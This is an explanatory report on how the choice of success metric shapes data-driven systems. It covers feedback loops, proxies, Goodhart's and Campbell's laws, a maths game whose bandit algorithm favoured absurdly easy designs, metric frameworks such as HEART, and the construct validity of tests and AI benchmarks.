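# Choosing the measure of success that drives a smart system, and what happens when it is the wrong one

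## What is a smart system, and what does its measure of success do?

A smart system is any arrangement of people, software or both that uses data about its results to choose its next action. Examples include a thermostat, a school that tests its pupils and reteaches what they missed, and an online shop that shows two versions of a page to different visitors and keeps the one that sells more. Each needs a measure of success, usually a number, to tell a good result from a bad one. Whoever chooses the measure determines much of what the system does, and often has to choose it before anyone knows how well it matches the system's purpose.

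This report follows *Designing Smart Systems* (Beardow, van der Maden and Lomas, 2020), which describes smart systems as "the use of outcome data to inform successful system action". Under this definition, people, software or both can connect the data to the action, as the paper's three cases show. Software automatically adjusts the educational game Battleship Numberline, the health and wellbeing system Zensus relies on human intelligence alone, and the educational software FactFlow combines the two. *Designing Data-Informed Intelligent Systems to Create Positive Impact* (Lomas, Patel and Forlizzi, 2021) argues for the same breadth from the computer scientist Peter Norvig's definition of intelligence, "the ability to select an action that is expected to maximize a performance measure", which does not require a computer. The paper adds that, by the same reasoning, an expensive "smart classroom"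 that does not improve outcomes is stupid.

Some writers, such as Hildebrandt in *Smart technologies*, use "smart" only for technology that adapts. This rules out a simple thermostat, which senses and acts but does not learn from the way people set it. Hildebrandt also notes that "smart" is not a technical term in computer science, law or social science, and may have started as marketing. The broad sense is more useful for questions about measures, because a badly chosen measure can do much the same damage whether a manager or a program acts on it. The harder word in the definition is "successful", because somebody has to decide what counts as success, and for whom, before any data can inform anything.

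### The five parts of a feedback loop

The concepts in this section come from cybernetics, the study of systems that steer themselves by feedback, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener set out in a 1948 book. In a feedback loop, a system acts, measures the effect, compares it with a goal and acts again. The loop has five parts: a sensor, a goal, a controller, an actuator and an environment.

Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 68 degrees Fahrenheit (20 Celsius) and its sensor, a thermometer, reads 65. The controller compares that reading with the goal, 68, and switches on the heater, which is the actuator. The environment is the room, which warms at a rate that depends on the weather, the walls and any open windows. When the sensor reads 68, the controller switches the heater off, the room starts to cool, and the cycle begins again. The environment is part of the system because it helps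 to cause the next reading. The controller responds only to that reading, so it doesn't need a model of draughts or insulation.

Mastery learning, a teaching method that the education researcher Benjamin Bloom studied, works the same way. The teacher spends two or three weeks on a unit, then sets a short test. If many pupils made the same mistake, the teacher explains the idea again in a different way. Pupils then help each other in twos and threes with the items they missed, and return to the teaching material for anything they still do not understand. They then take a parallel test. In the idealised version, a pupil repeats this cycle until they pass, and only then moves to the next topic. Lomas and colleagues compare it to "test-operate-test-exit", a scheme that the psychologists Miller, Galanter and Pribram published in 1960, in which a person tests a result, acts if it falls short, tests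 again, and leaves the loop on a pass.

A whole institution can also be a loop, though a slow one. In *Design for wellbeing during Covid-19*, Van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert (2022) describe a questionnaire they built for Delft University of Technology during the pandemic. The university used it in seven rounds of asking and responding. Staff who reported both low life satisfaction and a poor workspace at home wrote mostly about children who needed attention and about bad desks and chairs. The university could do nothing about the children, but it started a programme through which staff ordered ergonomic desks and chairs.

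| Part | Thermostat | Mastery-learning class | Delft questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Thermometer | Short test | Questions on wellbeing |
| Goal | 68 degrees | A pass on the topic | Better wellbeing during the pandemic |
| Controller | Device that compares reading and setting | Teacher | University governance |
| Actuator | Heater | Reteaching | Action by the university, such as the furniture programme |
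| Environment | Room | Pupils | Students and staff |

### The outcome, the metric and the proxy

People want to be comfortable, and perhaps to keep the heating bill down. The 68 degrees in the "goal" row of that table is a setting that somebody hopes will achieve this, not something people want for its own sake.

The intended outcome, V, is what the system is for, such as comfort, learning or health, whether or not anyone can measure it. The metric, M, is the number that the system records and acts on. A metric is a proxy when it stands in for an intended outcome that is hard, slow or costly to measure. If a shopkeeper wants revenue and counts revenue, M is not a proxy, because M and V are the same apart from mistakes at the till. In schools, hospitals and laboratories, M is nearly always a proxy.

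Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, describes such pairs of goals and proxies. In science the goal is true and relevant research, and the proxies include publication counts. In medicine the goal is patients' health, and the proxies include patient numbers and profit. Braganza attributes the gap between them mostly to practical limits. Somebody has to rank the options on a single scale by a deadline, so information about long-term results arrives too late to use. Money and effort are also limited, so a test can hold only so many questions, and a journal can send a paper to only so many reviewers. Convenience widens the gap further. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, gives the example of the h-index, which scores scientists by how often others cite their papers. Its inventor recommended it as "easily computable"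 from an existing database. Manheim objects that the choice depended largely on what data were available.

Braganza does not conclude that people should do without proxies, and it is hard to see how they could. But when a feedback loop relies on a proxy, V can affect the next action only through M. If some pupils in the mastery-learning class pass the second test by memorising answers, they move on just as they would if they had understood the material. Bloom reported in 1984 that over 70 per cent of pupils in mastery-learning classes reached a level that only 20 per cent reached under conventional teaching. The difference is large, but it comes from one set of controlled experiments and describes measured performance. A pass on the unit test cannot establish whether a pupil gained a lasting understanding, which is a question about V.

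### Holding a number steady and pushing it up

A controller can use a metric M in two ways. It can hold M near some level m*, acting when M drifts away and stopping when it returns, as the thermostat does and as the mastery-learning class does when it stops at a pass. Or it can maximise M by choosing, out of all the actions open to it, the one that makes M largest, as in Norvig's definition.

A thermostat that holds a room at 68 degrees stays within a range people have long lived in, so they know from experience how temperature relates to comfort there. If the same device were rewired to maximise temperature, it would keep running the heater past the point where anyone is comfortable, because it would have no target at which to stop. A maximiser with enough freedom will sooner or later reach values of M that nobody has seen before, where people can only guess how M relates to V. For instance,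 software that maximised playing time in Battleship Numberline mostly served players malformed versions of the game.

Van der Maden and colleagues describe their own project as "satisficing", the social scientist Herbert Simon's term for choosing a course of action by whether it reaches a level one aspires to, when nobody can determine the best solution. Satisficing is more cautious than maximising, but it doesn't guarantee that the measure will work. The central banks that gave rise to Goodhart's law were aiming at targets, not trying to make the money supply as large as possible, and their measure still failed.

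### Correcting the action and correcting the goal

An ordinary controller takes its metric and its goal as given, whether it holds the metric at a set level or maximises it. Argyris (1991), in *Teaching Smart People How to Learn*, calls this single-loop learning and gives the example of a thermostat that turns on the heat whenever the room falls below 68 degrees. Double-loop learning corrects the goal or the metric itself. Argyris imagines a thermostat that could ask "Why am I set at 68 degrees?" and explore whether another temperature would heat the room more economically. Lomas and colleagues suggest that such a thermostat would use the season and whether anyone was at home to choose the temperature.

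Argyris also wanted people to examine the reasoning behind their own conduct. He studied management consultants for 15 years and concluded that successful professionals are often bad at this because they have so little experience of failure. In one of his cases, a client had rated a consulting team fairly highly, but the team's manager thought the team had delivered less than it could have and less than the firm had promised. He called a meeting and spent about three hours discussing his own mistakes, then asked the consultants about theirs. They blamed the client and their managers, and the best suggestion any of them could offer was to "promise less".

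The marks (M) were good, so a single loop had nothing to correct. Only someone willing to doubt that the marks measured the value of the work (V) had a reason to call the meeting. The consultants suggested promising less, which would have closed the gap by changing the goal. A change of goal is an improvement only if it brings the system closer to V.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

A metric that is a reasonable guide when a designer chooses it can become a poor one later, sometimes partly because it was chosen. The best-known statement of this is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

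In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recounts that central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation, which they could influence only indirectly. They began to set targets for a monetary aggregate, which is a count of the money in an economy under a particular definition. Each country chose the aggregate that had so far kept the most stable relationship with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Goodhart allows that the oil shock and a property boom and bust would have weakened them in any case, but he found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates that the banks had targeted. McIntyre (2000) passes on one explanation from a reference book, which is that financial institutions can easily devise new types of financial assets. If a central bank restrains one kind of deposit, money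 may move into another.

Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, lists his *Problems of Monetary Management* as the first reference to Goodhart's law. He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", and says he based it on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He has since explained it in terms of incentives. People adjust their behaviour when they know what the authorities are aiming at, and the authorities, who want to report a success, may adjust their own behaviour or overlook manipulation. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) extends the idea to prediction algorithms. It models people who know that an algorithm will be used to judge them and who alter the data it uses,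 at some cost to themselves.

The most quoted version is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in Strathern (1997), *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the auditing of British universities, and follows a similar sentence by Keith Hoskin from the year before. One of her examples is the upper-second-class degree, which becomes less useful for distinguishing between students as everyone comes to expect one.

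Strathern's sentence is much broader than Goodhart's, and it drops his "tend to". Taken literally, it is too strong. A thermostat makes room temperature a target, and temperature remains a good guide to whether the room is warm, because air, unlike the banks and students, has nothing to gain from the measurement. Braganza notes that purely statistical mechanisms can also spoil a proxy, even when nobody stands to gain.

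Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, had independently reached a similar conclusion, and versions of his law go back to 1969. His full law has two parts. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure on others to falsify it, and the more likely its use is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to track. In the first part M stops being informative, and in the second V gets worse. Strathern's wording covers only the first, and M can stop being informative while V stays the same.

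Campbell, who called his evidence mostly anecdotal, wrote that in Chicago elaborate precautions protected the vote count and very few protected the census, yet people trusted the census more. He argued that this was because jobs, money and power had always depended on the vote count, whereas hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions.

Lomas and colleagues, citing Wikipedia, mistakenly credit Goodhart with a long passage taken nearly word for word from Campbell's essay on evaluating social programmes. The passage describes how achievement tests lose their value once scores become the goal of teaching, how Soviet factories made only the largest nails when planners set targets by weight, and how the American army judged its units in Vietnam by body counts. The shortened quotation also leaves out that Campbell reported only "rumors" that some schools gave pretests in a way designed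 to produce low scores, so that pupils would appear to gain more later.

Campbell's firmer evidence on schools came from an experiment in Texarkana, where contractors were paid according to pupils' gains on a test and taught the answers to questions that would be on it. An outside evaluator discovered this, and Campbell wanted social programmes to include such evaluators routinely. He also expected that using several indicators at once, all acknowledged to be imperfect, would reduce the problem, though he noted that an earlier critic of performance measures had doubted this.

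## What happened when an algorithm redesigned a maths game to maximise play?

Battleship Numberline is an online game in which children blow up ships and submarines by estimating where numbers fall on a line. BrainPOP's *Battleship Numberline Game Guide* (2014), a leaflet for teachers from the website that hosted the game, lists fractions, decimals, percentages and negative numbers among its topics. The designers wanted children to practise estimating. They let an algorithm choose between versions according to how much children played each one, and it ended up giving most players versions that the designers thought ridiculous.

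*Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments* (Lomas, Patel and colleagues, 2013) describes how a turn works. In the ship version, the player sees a ship on the line and types the number that matches its position. In the submarine version, the target is hidden, and the player clicks where a given number belongs, such as 20 on a line from 0 to 100. A bomb then falls on that spot, and the player gets an explosion and a gold star for a hit, or a splash and a correction for a miss. Nobody wins or loses, so children can stop whenever they like.

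The difficulty depends largely on the size of the target. If the submarine is at 20 and a player clicks at 29, the shot hits when the submarine covers a fifth of the line but misses when it covers a tenth.

The intended outcome, V, was learning, and the metric, M, was the amount of voluntary play. Lomas and colleagues explain in their 2021 account that learning was hard to measure, so they accepted engagement as an early sign of it. This was reasonable because classroom experiments had found that children estimated more accurately after only 20 minutes with the game. A child who played longer would probably learn more, at least while the game stayed the same.

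### How a multi-armed bandit works

The usual way to compare two versions of a product is an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one or the other and compares a metric. This gets slow when there are many versions. A 2012 experiment varied targets, time limits and other settings, with 14,400 possible combinations and about 70,000 game sessions. That was enough to study the effect of each setting, but there were fewer than five sessions per combination on average.

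A multi-armed bandit is an algorithm that moves users towards the better versions while the test is still running. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and has to decide which arm to pull next. In the game, each design is an arm, each new player is a pull, and the payoff is how much that player plays. A design may be in the lead only by luck, so the algorithm has to keep assigning some players to designs that look worse. Scott (2010) notes that people also call this trade-off "earn vs learn".

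Erraqabi, Lazaric and colleagues (2016), in *Rewards and errors in multi-arm bandits for interactive education*, give a rule that is simple enough to follow by hand. The algorithms that ran on Battleship Numberline were different ones, but they also switched between trying out designs and serving the leader. Suppose that player number t is about to arrive, that nᵢ earlier players have had design i, and that their average payoff was x̄ᵢ. If payoff is all that matters, the rule becomes:

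If the smallest nᵢ is below c√t, show the design with the smallest nᵢ. Otherwise, show the design with the highest x̄ᵢ.

The constant c sets how much the algorithm explores. The table shows an example with seven players, c = 0.5 and three designs, which have small, medium and huge targets. All the payoffs are invented.

| Player (t) | c√t | Design shown, and why | Estimates the player makes | Averages so far (small / medium / huge) |
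|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Small, not yet tried | 12 | 12 / – / – |
| 2 | 0.71 | Medium, not yet tried | 18 | 12 / 18 / – |
| 3 | 0.87 | Huge, not yet tried | 10 | 12 / 18 / 10 |
| 4 | 1.00 | Medium, the leader | 8 | 12 / 13 / 10 |
| 5 | 1.12 | Small, tried only once | 10 | 11 / 13 / 10 |
| 6 | 1.22 | Huge, tried only once | 30 | 11 / 13 / 20 |
| 7 | 1.32 | Huge, the leader | 22 | 11 / 13 / 20.7 |

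After three players the huge target was in last place, and a rule that always chose the leading option might never have tried it again. The forced trial with player 6 corrected the estimate. Forced trials then become rarer, because √t grows slowly. The next are at players 17 and 18, then 37 and 38. If the huge target keeps its lead, 90 of the first 100 players get it.

This efficiency leaves little data on the designs the algorithm drops. Erraqabi and colleagues compared several algorithms using data from 34,197 players of another fractions game, Treefrog Treasure, which had 64 versions. A standard bandit algorithm, which seeks the highest payoff, earned 93.0 per cent of what the best version would have earned on average, against 91.6 per cent for splitting players evenly among the versions. However, it ranked the versions less accurately than algorithms that gave more weight to estimating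 all of them. In Battleship Numberline, a designer who later wanted to check whether a rejected version had taught children more would have had few players to study.

The rule is not specific to maths games or to children. *Statistical Consequences of using Multiarmed Bandits to Conduct Adaptive Educational Experiments* explains that the payoff is whatever outcome the experimenter uses to define success. A teaching experiment could use a pupil's score on the next problem, but the Battleship Numberline experiment used the amount of play.

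### The two experiments

Lomas, Forlizzi and colleagues (2016), in *Interface design optimization as a multi-armed bandit problem*, report two experiments that compared bandits with random assignment. In the first, the team split 10,832 players at random among three algorithms. Each algorithm tested the same six designs, which combined the two types of target with three sizes. All three found designs that kept children playing more, so by this measure automatic design succeeded.

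For the second experiment, with 5,849 players, Lomas and colleagues added some designs that they considered "ridiculously bad". Students played several of these the most, including one with an enormous submarine as the target. The algorithm therefore gave the bad designs to most of the players, and people began phoning the team to report bugs. The team had to explain that the game had no bug and that the software was choosing the designs that students played most.

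The result surprised the researchers, perhaps because many psychologists and game designers at the time believed that people play longest at a moderate level of difficulty. In a study of online chess, for instance, players reported most enjoyment against opponents they had about a 20 per cent chance of beating. If children felt the same way about Battleship Numberline, they would soon tire of an absurdly easy version, and the algorithm would reject it without anyone's help.

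In 2013 Lomas and colleagues reported that players made 34 per cent more estimates with the largest of three target sizes, which they hit 63 per cent of the time, than with the smallest, which they hit 29 per cent of the time. In a further experiment, the team tested targets as large as 40 per cent of the line. The designers thought these "simply too easy", but engagement still did not fall.

Children may not simply prefer easy games. *Is Difficulty Overrated?* (2017) reports an experiment with 10,472 participants in an online educational game, in which some players received a random difficulty level and others chose their own. The easiest levels were the most motivating when the experimenters assigned them, but moderate levels were the most motivating when players chose. This difference could not have appeared in a bandit algorithm's data, because the algorithm always assigns the level.

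The choice of unit also mattered. The 2021 account describes the metric as the duration of voluntary play in some places and as the total number of trials (estimates) in another. In the 2013 data, these two measures favour different types of target. Children made an average of 17.0 estimates in 60 seconds with submarines and 12.2 estimates in 73 seconds with ships, because clicking on a submarine's location is quicker than typing a ship's. A bandit that counts estimates will therefore tend to choose submarines, and one that counts seconds will tend to choose ships, regardless of what either type of target teaches.

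### The algorithm worked and the metric did not

Lomas and colleagues blame the metric rather than the algorithm, and they seem right, because the bandit algorithm did find the designs that children played most, as it was set up to do.

The rough formula V = M × q helps explain why a sensible proxy failed. V is the total a child learns, M is the number of estimates the child makes, and q is how much the child learns from each one. While the design stays fixed, q stays roughly fixed too, so more play means more learning. But the bandit changed the design, which can alter q, and it had data only on M. A version that doubled play but cut the learning per estimate by three quarters would have scored as a large improvement, even though it halved total learning.

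The bandit also sent more players to the bad designs than an even split would have. Lomas and colleagues raise the ethics of such experiments in education, and point out that bandits give fewer people the low-performing versions. That is an advantage when the metric ranks the versions correctly, but when the ranking is wrong, the bandit moves players away from the good versions. Spotify's *What is a Multi-Armed Bandit?*, a company guide to product testing, recommends bandits when the only question is which version does best on a single metric, as with headlines and advertisements. A game meant to teach fractions doesn't fit that description unless the metric includes some measure of learning.

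Once the bad designs were available, the metric gave the algorithm no reason to avoid them. But the team had deliberately included those designs, so the experiment doesn't show how likely an algorithm would be to find them in an ordinary search.

### Requirements that nobody had written down

Lomas and colleagues knew that their metric left out learning. It also left out things they had never thought of as goals, such as aesthetic appeal, which they noticed they cared about only when they saw how large the submarine had become. Few designers would think to specify that the submarine should be recognisable, or that the game should not look broken to a teacher.

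In the first experiment, nobody needed to specify that the winning design had to be acceptable, because people had picked the six designs and presumably would not have picked an ugly or broken one. Their selection kept out bad designs, which the metric could not do. Adding the bad designs removed that protection. The team had called those designs ridiculous before any child played them, but it had not put that judgement anywhere that could affect the algorithm's choice.

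The team's monitoring screen showed how each version performed, but had no screenshots of the versions or links to them, so anyone watching it would have seen the enormous submarine only as a high score. The people who phoned had no scores, but the fault was obvious to them because they had seen the game. Lomas and colleagues concluded that designers need to see the designs and the scores together, and that a better overall evaluation criterion (the single metric that decides whether a change has succeeded) might have combined accuracy with the amount of play.

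### Did the winning designs teach less?

The 2021 account describes the winning designs as an educational failure, but neither it nor the abstract of the 2016 paper reports any measure of what players learned. The claim that these designs taught less therefore rests on the designers' judgement. That judgement is plausible, because when a target fills much of the line, a poor estimate still earns an explosion and a star, and players less often see the correction that follows a miss.

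The best evidence that easier versions of the game teach less comes from the earlier experiments. In 2013 Lomas and colleagues studied 1,392 players who had made more than 30 estimates with decimals, and compared how quickly their errors shrank over the first 30. Players with large targets improved more slowly than players with small ones (p = 0.02). The researchers call this preliminary. It covers only children who kept playing, who may not be typical, and estimating with a large target may involve a different kind of learning. Still, the finding fits a broader pattern in research on memory. The Learning Scientists' *Unwanted Ease* describes how rereading a passage leads to better scores than repeated recall on an immediate test but worse scores after a delay, though it also warns against assuming that difficulty is always good.

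Some of the 2013 evidence points the other way. In the first of those experiments, children with larger targets estimated as accurately as the others, at about 79 per cent, so the easier game had not made them careless. They may also have learned as much overall despite learning more slowly per estimate, because the largest targets drew 34 per cent more estimates. If early and late estimates taught equally, children with the largest targets would have ended up behind only if each estimate taught them at least a quarter less than it taught the others. Early practice probably teaches more than late practice, so a smaller shortfall per estimate could have left them behind. The 2013 analysis found a difference in the rate of learning but did not compare how much children had learned by the time they stopped.

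Players in the large 2012 experiment began with a short test of four estimates, and the team could have measured learning directly by setting a similar test at the end. But children leave an online game whenever they like, and those who quit would never have taken the second test. Each design would have been judged only on the children who stayed, and some designs kept more children than others.

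## How do designers turn a goal into a number the system can act on?

The Battleship Numberline team settled for measuring how much people played because learning was hard to measure. *Measuring the User Experience on a Large Scale* (2010) describes a method that Rodden, Hutchinson and Fu developed at Google. The method starts from the goal instead of the data a team already has.

### Goals, signals and metrics

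In the Goals-Signals-Metrics method, a team first agrees on what it wants a product to achieve. It then looks for signals, which are things people would do or feel if the product were achieving that goal. Finally, it turns the best signals into metrics, each with an exact definition, such as an average per user.

GV's *How to choose the right UX metrics for your product*, a Google researcher's guide to measuring user experience (UX), applies the steps to YouTube. The goal was for people to enjoy the videos they watched and keep discovering more. The number of videos watched was one possible signal, but the time spent watching was a better one. The metric was the average number of minutes each user watched per day.

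Each step leaves out part of the goal. Minutes watched don't measure discovery, since someone can watch a single channel all day, and they don't distinguish enjoyment from habit. *Developing and evaluating a design method for positive artificial intelligence* (Van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert, 2024) begins with a viewer who is still watching a streaming service at 3 a.m. and regrets it. That viewer would raise YouTube's average minutes watched. The metric is also much like duration of play, which was the wrong measure for the algorithm in Battleship Numberline. A team can therefore follow all three steps and still choose a bad metric, though it will at least have a written goal to check the metric against.

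Lomas and colleagues recommend starting one step earlier, with the organisation's values, and writing down how values, goals, outcomes and metrics connect. For the maths game, the value might be that children should understand numbers, and the goal that they estimate fractions accurately. The signal would be shrinking errors, and the metric could be the average fall in error from the start of play to the end. Writing out these links could help a team spot goals it isn't measuring and metrics unrelated to any goal.

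To help teams think of goals, Rodden and colleagues offer five categories, whose initials spell HEART.

| Category | What it covers | Example from Google |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Attitudes, usually from surveys | Satisfaction with the iGoogle homepage, from a weekly survey |
| Engagement | How often or how deeply people use a product | Share of active Gmail users who visited on five or more days in the past week |
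| Adoption | New users | Accounts created in the last seven days |
| Retention | Users who stay | Share of one week's users who are still active three months later |
| Task success | Whether people can do what they came to do | Error rates in Google Maps with one search box instead of two |

The categories were a response to cruder metrics such as page views and weekly users. Page views can rise because people get lost in a confusing design. The number of weekly users can grow even if nobody from last week came back.

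HEART metrics can also be misread. When Google redesigned iGoogle, satisfaction fell and later recovered. The team concluded that users had disliked the change itself and then got used to it, so the team kept the new design. But average satisfaction would also have recovered if the unhappiest users had left and stopped answering the survey. A retention metric could help distinguish these explanations, which is a good reason to use more than one HEART category. Rodden and colleagues had used the method with teams on more than 20 products and found it helpful, but they don't compare those teams with others that chose their metrics differently.

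### Combining several metrics into one

When a team has several metrics, a new design can improve one and worsen another. For example, when Microsoft's search engine tested adverts with extra links to the advertiser's site, the links raised revenue but worsened measures of user engagement (Bing, 2013). An overall evaluation criterion is meant to settle such conflicts. According to *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), which discusses testing at Spotify, it can be one metric that stands for everything important, or a formula such as a weighted sum.

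Suppose a search engine tests two designs against its current one, and scores each with this formula:

Score = w × (% change in revenue per user) + (1 − w) × (% change in visits per user)

The figures below are invented.

| Design | Revenue | Visits | Score with w = 0.5 | Score with w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More adverts | +3% | −1% | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| Clearer results | +0.5% | +0.5% | +0.5 | +0.5 |

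With equal weights, the design with more adverts scores highest. When the weight on revenue, w, is 0.2, it scores below even the current design. The winner changes at w = 0.375. The weights determine how much extra revenue makes up for a loss of visits. At w = 0.5, a 1 per cent gain in revenue offsets a 1 per cent loss of visits, while at w = 0.2 it takes a 4 per cent gain.

The effect of equal weights depends on the units, so they are less neutral than they may look. Suppose a typical test moves revenue by 2 per cent and visits by 0.5 per cent. If the team divides each change by its typical size before adding them, equal weights give −0.25 for more adverts and +0.625 for clearer results, so the winner changes again. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) sets two weights at 0.5 each. Equal weights are easier to defend there because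 Airbnb was combining two estimators of how well a ranking performs, rather than two goals that might conflict.

Designers can avoid setting an exchange rate between two metrics by making one a guardrail, which must not get worse while the other improves. Bing's stated criterion for the advert links was that they increase revenue per user without degrading key engagement metrics. The links failed that criterion, even though Bing valued the difference at tens of millions of dollars.

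Changing the weights in a formula can't fix it if the metrics are wrong. Kohavi (2012) describes a bug that gave some Bing users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent, presumably because people who couldn't find what they wanted searched again and clicked on more adverts. Bing used measures of both kinds to judge its progress, and any weighted sum of the two with positive weights would have risen, making the bug look like a success.

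Splitting a search engine's queries per user into visits per user times queries per visit helps because a better engine should bring people back more often, but they may need fewer queries each time. *Introduction and Motivation*, a book chapter that discusses experiments at Bing, explains that Bing weighs revenue against several measures of user experience, including visits per user, because pursuing revenue alone could lead it to cover the site with adverts.

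*Risk-aware product decisions* warns that building such a criterion takes long research and broad agreement within the company, that a complicated formula makes results hard to interpret, and that a large company may need more than one criterion.

### Does the number measure what its name suggests?

A team might call its weighted sum "user experience", but the name doesn't show that the sum measures user experience. Social scientists call a concept like this a construct, and a measure has construct validity to the extent that it measures the construct it is named after. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that computer scientists often treat a construct and its measure as the same thing, and so miss the differences between them.

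One basic check is reliability, or whether a measure gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience. A statistical model used his pupils' test results to score him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. They also cite Britain's Universal Credit system, which measured monthly income by adding up the wages received within a one-month window. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. Moving the start of the window by a few days would have exposed the problem.

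A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. Jacobs and Wallach set out seven aspects of validity. The examples in the table are about income as a measure of socioeconomic status, except the last, which is about teacher scores.

| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A chief executive ranks above a barista |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Income leaves out wealth, education and occupation |
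| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same concept? | It partly agrees with measures that include wealth and education |
| Discriminant | Does it track a different concept too closely? | A perfect correlation with gender would be a warning |
| Predictive | Does it predict related things that are not part of it? | It should say something about what people buy |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what researchers expect of the concept? | People with low incomes have worse health, though wealthy students are an exception |
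| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Schools dismissed teachers over low scores that other evidence contradicted |

Validity is a matter of degree, and passing one check is not enough to establish it. Two measures may agree because they share a fault, as two ratings of teachers probably would if both were based on the same tests.

In practice, designers often compromise on validity. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care about how they choose what a model should predict. Most worked with whatever data they had. They tended to be flexible about validity but strict about predictive accuracy, and one used a fixed accuracy threshold to decide whether a project should continue. Another wanted to predict complications of diabetes, found heart problems too hard to predict, and switched to kidney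 function. Kidney function was closely related to the model's input data, so it was unclear whether the model had predicted anything of substance. The data scientist accepted this because the project was only a demonstration of a method. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that data scientists treat accuracy more strictly because it can be expressed as a single number, whereas judging validity requires weighing several kinds of evidence.

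They also defend this way of working because some faults show up only in use. One team built an essay-marking tool using the accuracy measure most common in research. The model that scored best on that measure almost never gave the top mark, and some pupils submitted an essay dozens of times trying to get it. The team then changed its measure.

AI developers face the same problem when they build benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used a team of 29 experts to review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4 per cent came with any evidence of construct validity, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to measure. Most defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. One benchmark, GSM8K, uses school maths problems to test reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider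 it generally valid for school maths, but less clearly so for logical reasoning in general. Models also do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because some of the originals were in their training data.

Researchers have proposed working out more fully what a test should measure before anyone writes it. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) recommends breaking a broad concept such as reasoning into parts and listing the observable behaviour that would count as evidence of each. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) asks for a theory of how reasoning relates to other abilities, which test results could contradict.

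Even careful tests of validity can disagree. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and now appear on AI leaderboards next to academic tests. The main analysis covered 96 versions of AI models with scores on twelve benchmarks, four of them economic. After allowing for what all twelve share, the economic benchmarks should have formed their own group if they measured a separate ability, and they did not. But when Zhu predicted each economic score from the other eleven benchmarks, assuming three underlying abilities worked slightly better than assuming one, which suggests that a single general score misses something.

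However, the three-ability version also predicted the eight other benchmarks better, and it predicted the economic ones worse under a different family of prediction methods. There may well be more than one ability to measure, but neither test gives much reason to think the economic benchmarks isolate one of them. Zhu did not compare the scores with how well the models do real paid work, which a buyer would most want to know.

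### Which maths topics should a company improve?

Designers may have a valid measure and still not know what to do. Lomas and colleagues wanted to use data from a digital learning product to reduce the poverty achievement gap, the difference in school results between children from poor and better-off families. They put the US gap at 1.2 standard deviations, about twice the gap between white and Black pupils, but they still needed a way to choose which lessons to improve first.

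They ranked the maths topics by three criteria. The first was low scores, which showed need. Because pupils can do badly on a topic that matters little, the second was how strongly a school's results on the topic correlated with its end-of-year test results. The third was how strongly the topic results correlated with poverty, measured by the share of pupils who qualified for free or cheaper lunches. "Rounding decimals" came top. Lomas and colleagues suggest that pupils who can't round decimals may not understand place value, which they need for much of the maths that follows.

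This explanation is plausible, but it also shows why the correlations are not enough to decide what to improve. If a weak grasp of place value lowers both rounding scores and end-of-year results, better lessons on rounding might teach pupils the rule and raise their rounding scores without changing their end-of-year results. The correlation would look the same if weak rounding did cause the poor results. Poverty could also lower both scores in other ways, such as through missed school. And because the data are averages for whole schools, they do not show that the pupils who struggle with rounding are the ones who do badly at the end of the year.

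Lomas and colleagues acknowledge that only controlled experiments could show whether improving these topics is the best way to reduce the gap. Researchers could, for example, give improved rounding lessons to a random half of high-poverty schools and improved lessons on a topic further down the list to the other half, then compare their end-of-year results.

Lomas and colleagues measure the gap between poorer and better-off schools by the correlation between school poverty and school performance. That correlation would also fall if better-off schools got worse, so the measure needs a guardrail against a drop in their results.

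Lomas and colleagues found that educational companies had little financial reason to act on the ranking, because better results for pupils did not necessarily increase sales.

### Standard scales or local questions?

Lomas and colleagues concede that high-poverty schools might do better to focus on pupils' wellbeing than on test scores. Wellbeing was also the goal of My Wellness Check, a questionnaire that Delft University of Technology ran during the pandemic. It drew 18,476 responses over seven rounds.

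Van der Maden and colleagues argue that psychologists' standard wellbeing scales often fail to suggest any action. One scale includes the statement "I am a hard worker in my classes". If most students disagree with it, their teacher still doesn't know what to change. The Delft team instead asked about concrete conditions, such as the workspace at home. A bad chair is only one possible contributor to low wellbeing, but a university can replace it, as Delft did through its furniture programme.

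The team also assigned students at random to My Wellness Check or one of two standard scales, and compared how well each predicted life satisfaction. My Wellness Check explained 53% of the variation in life satisfaction between students, compared with 51% for the Warwick-Edinburgh Mental Well-being Scale and 42% for the College Student Subjective Wellbeing Questionnaire.

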